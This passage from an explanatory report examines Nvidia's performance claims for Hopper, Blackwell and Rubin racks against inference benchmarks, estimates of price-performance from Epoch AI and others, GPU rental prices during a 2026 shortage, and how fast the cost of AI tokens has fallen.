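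SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* warns that when a system uses separate GPUs for prompts and answers, the benchmark divides by only one of the two groups. This should make such a system look cheaper than it is, so it probably does not explain the cases where the racks lost.

### "Jensen math"

Before these tests, SemiAnalysis had been one of the sharper critics of Nvidia's numbers. Its article *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) described three rules of "Jensen math". The oldest is to quote peak speeds with sparsity. Another is to add up the traffic in both directions, so an NVLink connection that carries 900 gigabytes a second each way is listed at 1.8 terabytes a second, although network engineers normally quote one direction. The newest was to count dies instead of whole GPUs. Nvidia had announced the first Rubin rack as the "NVL144", even though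 it held 72 GPUs, like the Blackwell rack before it. Nvidia has since gone back to the name NVL72.

Nvidia did this again in a video at GTC 2026, claiming "40 million times more compute in just ten years". The same video listed Nvidia's first AI computer, from 2016, at 170 TFLOP/s and a Rubin rack at 3.6 million TFLOP/s. The rack's figure is 21,000 times higher, or about 2,400 times higher per GPU, but the two figures use different number formats. The remaining factor of almost 2,000 cannot come from a single rack.

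These rules cannot inflate a count of tokens per megawatt or per dollar, so SemiAnalysis gave the InferenceX results more weight than it had given Nvidia's specifications.

### Early results for Rubin

NVIDIA (2026) announced at CES in January 2026 that Rubin would produce tokens at about one-tenth of Blackwell's cost, and a month later it promised up to ten times the throughput per megawatt. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave published results for R1 on a pre-production rack that seemed to support the throughput promise. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) checked the comparison in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* but could not verify CoreWeave's measurements.

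Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's tenfold gain holds at about 150 tokens per second per user, and only against a GB200 rack running software from 2025. Against a GB300 rack with current software, Rubin had about twice the throughput per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second and about four times near 200. The ratio reached 5.4 at 300, where the GB300 could barely run the model. The cost savings were smaller because a Rubin GPU costs more to own and run, an estimated $3.57 an hour compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, each token cost about 1.5 times as much on the GB200 as on Rubin.

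MLPerf results are similar. In the September 2026 round, Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack with the same number of GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Rubin may still improve a good deal, because its software is new and R1 is too small to make full use of Rubin's larger and faster memory.

### The yearly pace

In 2024, Huang hoped performance would double or triple every year. Over the three years from the first Hopper chip to the GB300, that would mean a gain of 8 to 27 times.

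| Blackwell rack compared with Hopper | Gain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceX, per GPU, 116 tokens/s per user | 100 times | 4.6 times |
| InferenceX, per megawatt, 116 tokens/s per user | 50 times | 3.7 times |
| *Tripling every year* | *27 times* | *3 times* |
| MLPerf server test, per GPU, 2026 software | 14.5 times | 2.4 times |
| InferenceX, per dollar, 40 tokens/s per user | 9.7 times | 2.1 times |
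| *Doubling every year* | *8 times* | *2 times* |
| MLPerf server test, per GPU, 2025 software | 5.2 times | 1.7 times |
| *Doubling every two years* | *2.8 times* | *1.4 times* |

The best results beat the top of Huang's range, the more typical ones are close to the bottom, and even the lowest is ahead of Moore's law. The rates depend on the start and end dates. Counting to the tests of early 2026 makes the period about three and a half years, which would lower the rate of 2.1 to 1.9. But the MLPerf and per-megawatt rows start from the H200, a later Hopper chip with faster memory, so the true pace since 2022 was somewhat higher than the rates in those rows.

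Part of this gain will be hard to repeat. The number of GPUs on one NVLink network rose from 8 to 72 between Hopper and Blackwell, but Rubin's standard rack stays at 72, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will go to 144. Rubin has still roughly doubled throughput per megawatt at ordinary speeds about a year after the GB300, which is again the low end of Huang's forecast. It did so with 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and faster arithmetic rather than a bigger network.

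## What buyers get for their money

*CES 2025* (Xiao, 2025) reports that Huang said in his keynote that Blackwell delivered four times the performance per watt and three times the performance per dollar, so a company could train a model three times as large on the same budget. Nvidia's promise of cheaper AI depends on performance per dollar, or price-performance, as well as speed, because a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much does not make computing cheaper.

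### What a dollar of hardware buys

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much peak performance buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so that a chip gets no credit merely for running 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones. It then divided the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars:

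*performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)*

The chips on which buyers spend the most therefore count the most.

| Chip, last quarter of 2025 | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
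| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Around the time of the keynote, the GB200 gave about 1.9 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100. The ratio later fell to 1.76 because the H100 became slightly cheaper. The GB300 reached 2.3 times, still short of three. A buyer who also switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would have got 3.8 times from the GB200, but Huang was talking about training, for which Nvidia expected developers to use 8 bits. The rack's faster links, which peak speeds don't reflect, could explain the shortfall.

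Over the three years, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66%, includes the 41% a year implied by the 1975 form of Moore's law, but not the yearly doubling that Huang hoped for as a minimum.

Growth in price-performance was also very uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Most buyers were moving from the A100 to the H100, which gave less than 30% more performance per dollar, and the H100's price hardly fell. Some also bought the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, which gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. After mid-2024, price-performance roughly doubled each year as the GB200 and GB300 grew to almost 80% of spending. Because the data include only one big generational change, the average rate depends a good deal on how it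 is calculated. Simply comparing the first and last quarters gives a gain of 2.5 times, or about 40% a year.

Epoch AI found that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew 37-fold in nine years, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it about 23-fold.

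Much of this lead over Moore's law seems to come from 4-bit arithmetic after all. Multiplying speed by the number of bits cancels the effect of the format only if halving the bits doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the B300, the version of the same GPU for ordinary servers, runs 4-bit numbers 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones. With this adjustment, its 4-bit speed is about 184 times the P100's, close to Epoch AI's 200, but its 8-bit speed is only 118 times the P100's. At 5.5 times the price, the 8-bit gain per dollar is about 21 times, slightly below Moore's law. A buyer who needs 8-bit numbers would get about 1.5 times as much speed per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100, less than the older GB200 offers.

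### Other estimates

Most other estimates of price-performance are also close to Moore's law or below it.

| Estimate | Years | Speed counted | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, with sparsity | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 50% |
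| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | Speed × bits | 49% |
| *Moore's law, 1975 form* | | | *41%* |
| *Hyper Moore's law, low end* | | | *100%* |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year and launch prices by about 15%. Speed per dollar therefore grew by about 41% a year (1.62 divided by 1.15 is 1.41), about a third less than speed alone. The most powerful chip of each year improved slightly less per dollar than the whole group, because its price rose by 23% a year. These prices are not adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's figure falls from 49% to 45%, which is closer to the 41% found here.

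In the oldest estimate, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs made by Nvidia, AMD and Intel. That is slightly slower than Moore's law and much slower than the rate Huang claimed. The estimate measured 32-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia was focusing on shorter number formats, and its data ended before the H100. It also gave a rarely used graphics card as much weight as a best-selling AI chip. A later Epoch AI study put the growth at 30% a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit speeds and launch prices. This approach compares old and new chips consistently, but it misses most of what AI companies now pay for.

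The MIT study found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. When bandwidth limits inference, buyers gain much less from each new generation of chips than the figures for arithmetic suggest, unless they also switch to number formats with fewer bits.

All these estimates use peak speeds and approximate prices. Nvidia rarely publishes a price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations because they could not find prices for them. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips and counts only the chip or its module. Buyers also pay for electricity, and Epoch AI notes that servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the bill.

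Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. The first figure is from an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Together, the figures suggest that each unit of peak arithmetic could, on average, handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This agrees with the InferenceX tests, in which Blackwell's advantage per dollar was far larger than its peak speed implied.

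### Nvidia's margin

Nvidia charges several times what a chip costs to make. Live in the Future, a website that covers the chip industry, cites an Epoch AI estimate that a B200 costs between $5,700 and $7,300 to produce. At a selling price of about $35,000, Nvidia keeps about $28,500, or roughly 80%. Some of that money pays for research and software, so it isn't all profit, but the margin still gives Nvidia a lot of room to decide who benefits from a faster chip.

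Nvidia's margin also explains most of the apparent advantage of Google's chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until recently did not sell them. Epoch AI therefore prices a TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but an Nvidia chip at what customers pay Nvidia. Google does get TPUs at that lower cost, but Epoch AI warns that this method makes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. If Nvidia sold Blackwell chips at cost, their performance per dollar would be more than five times as high, or about 9 on the scale in the first table, ahead of the TPU's 5.9. That comparison is a little unfair to Google, because the price it pays includes a margin for Broadcom, which helps make the chips.

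A high margin slows the growth of performance per dollar only if the margin is rising. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites two news reports of price increases of 15% to 17% on Blackwell and Rubin systems that ship in early 2027. A 15% increase would reduce performance per dollar by 13%, though some of the increase may reflect the rising cost of memory chips rather than a larger margin.

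### Renting a GPU

Many AI companies rent their GPUs from cloud providers. In a competitive market, rents for old chips should fall when better ones arrive. If a Blackwell GPU does the work of several H100s but costs only twice as much as one, nobody should pay the old rent for an H100. Rents roughly followed this pattern for a while. IntuitionLabs cites a SemiAnalysis index that shows short-term H100 rentals falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026.

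By then, however, rents had stopped falling and started to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. Demand from coding agents and image and video generators grew faster than supply, although most people in the industry had expected Blackwell to push the price down. Memory also became so expensive that some operators postponed new data centers. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

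SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells data on the market, so it has a commercial interest in what it reports, but others report the same trend. The investor Tunguz cites an index in which the short-term rental price of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in the six weeks to mid-April. According to Nvidia's transcript, Huang told the GTC audience in March that cloud prices were also rising for Ampere, the generation of the 2020 A100. He attributed the rise to the large number of programs that run on Nvidia's chips, which keeps old chips useful, and said that software updates keep lowering the cost of computing after the sale.

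Huang's explanation is probably partly right, since customers would not pay more to rent a chip they couldn't use. But the rent increase is a problem for his larger claim. When capacity is sold out, rent depends on what the most eager customers will pay rather than on what the newest chip can do per dollar. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before demand fell. If rent rises by 40%, a customer's software must produce 40% more tokens to keep the cost per token the same, which is unlikely on a chip as mature as Hopper.

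The shortage also reduces what renters gain from a new generation. In August 2026, the median on-demand price was $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, according to Akash Network. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in the same format but cost 1.8 times as much to rent, so renters got a little over 20% more peak performance per dollar. Companies that bought their chips before the shortage did much better.

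### The price of a token

Most people who use AI pay for tokens or a subscription rather than buying or renting GPUs, and the price of tokens has fallen much faster than the price of computing. In 2025 Epoch AI identified the cheapest model that could match a given benchmark score at each date. The original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, cost $0.12 per million and did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across six benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

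Hardware cannot explain declines of that size, because Epoch AI found that the average dollar bought only 23% more performance in 2024 than in 2023. The estimate of those declines also has weaknesses, since it left out reasoning models, which use far more tokens, and developers can tune small models to do well on familiar benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges both points and now estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

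That range agrees with the most careful study so far, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which also comes from MIT FutureTech. It multiplies the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the price of each token, so it counts the extra expense of models that write at length. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, it estimates that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, between April 2024 and November 2025.

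To explain the fall, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell the same open model, so its price should stay close to its cost. If prices fall faster across all models than among open ones, shrinking margins are a likely reason. For hardware, the researchers assumed that costs fall by 30% a year, and they attributed the rest to algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. Their results imply this breakdown, in which the three factors multiply to give the total:

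| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| **Total** | **5.3 times** | **11.7 times** |

On this estimate, better hardware is a minor reason for cheaper AI. The figure for competition is the least certain, because the confidence intervals for open models and for all models overlap widely. The figure for hardware may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues took it from Epoch AI's older work on peak speeds. That work leaves out the gains from linked racks and from Nvidia's own software, so the estimate counts some of those gains under "algorithms". If hardware and Nvidia's software together improved 2.1 times a year, as InferenceX measured at moderate speeds, about 2.2 times would remain for everything else. Nvidia would then account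 for about half of the fall in the cost of open models. This probably overstates Nvidia's share, since most of the computing power in use during those months still came from Hopper chips.

Rates of decline also vary widely around the average. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Posted prices fall more slowly when the score isn't held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Developers in each class pass on some of their progress as better models instead of lower prices.

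### Why a task can cost more

A task can cost more even while tokens get cheaper if a better answer takes enough extra tokens, as with the reasoning models of early 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while any fixed score became much cheaper to reach. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

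The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. Developers have improved recent models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. He thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers can spread the one-time cost of training over all their users, but every long answer adds a new cost.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million. Its tokens were about three times as expensive, but the test still cost only a little over a third as much. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline Epoch AI considers plausible. Epoch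 AI adds that the decline may slow, because very small models may never be good at general work, and cheap models that imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable than their scores suggest.

The two arguments apply to different customers. A company that uses AI to sort invoices needs the same ability every year, so it can switch to a cheaper model as soon as one is good enough. If a company competes on the quality of its software, it may want the best model available, and its bill can rise even if Nvidia delivers everything Huang promised.
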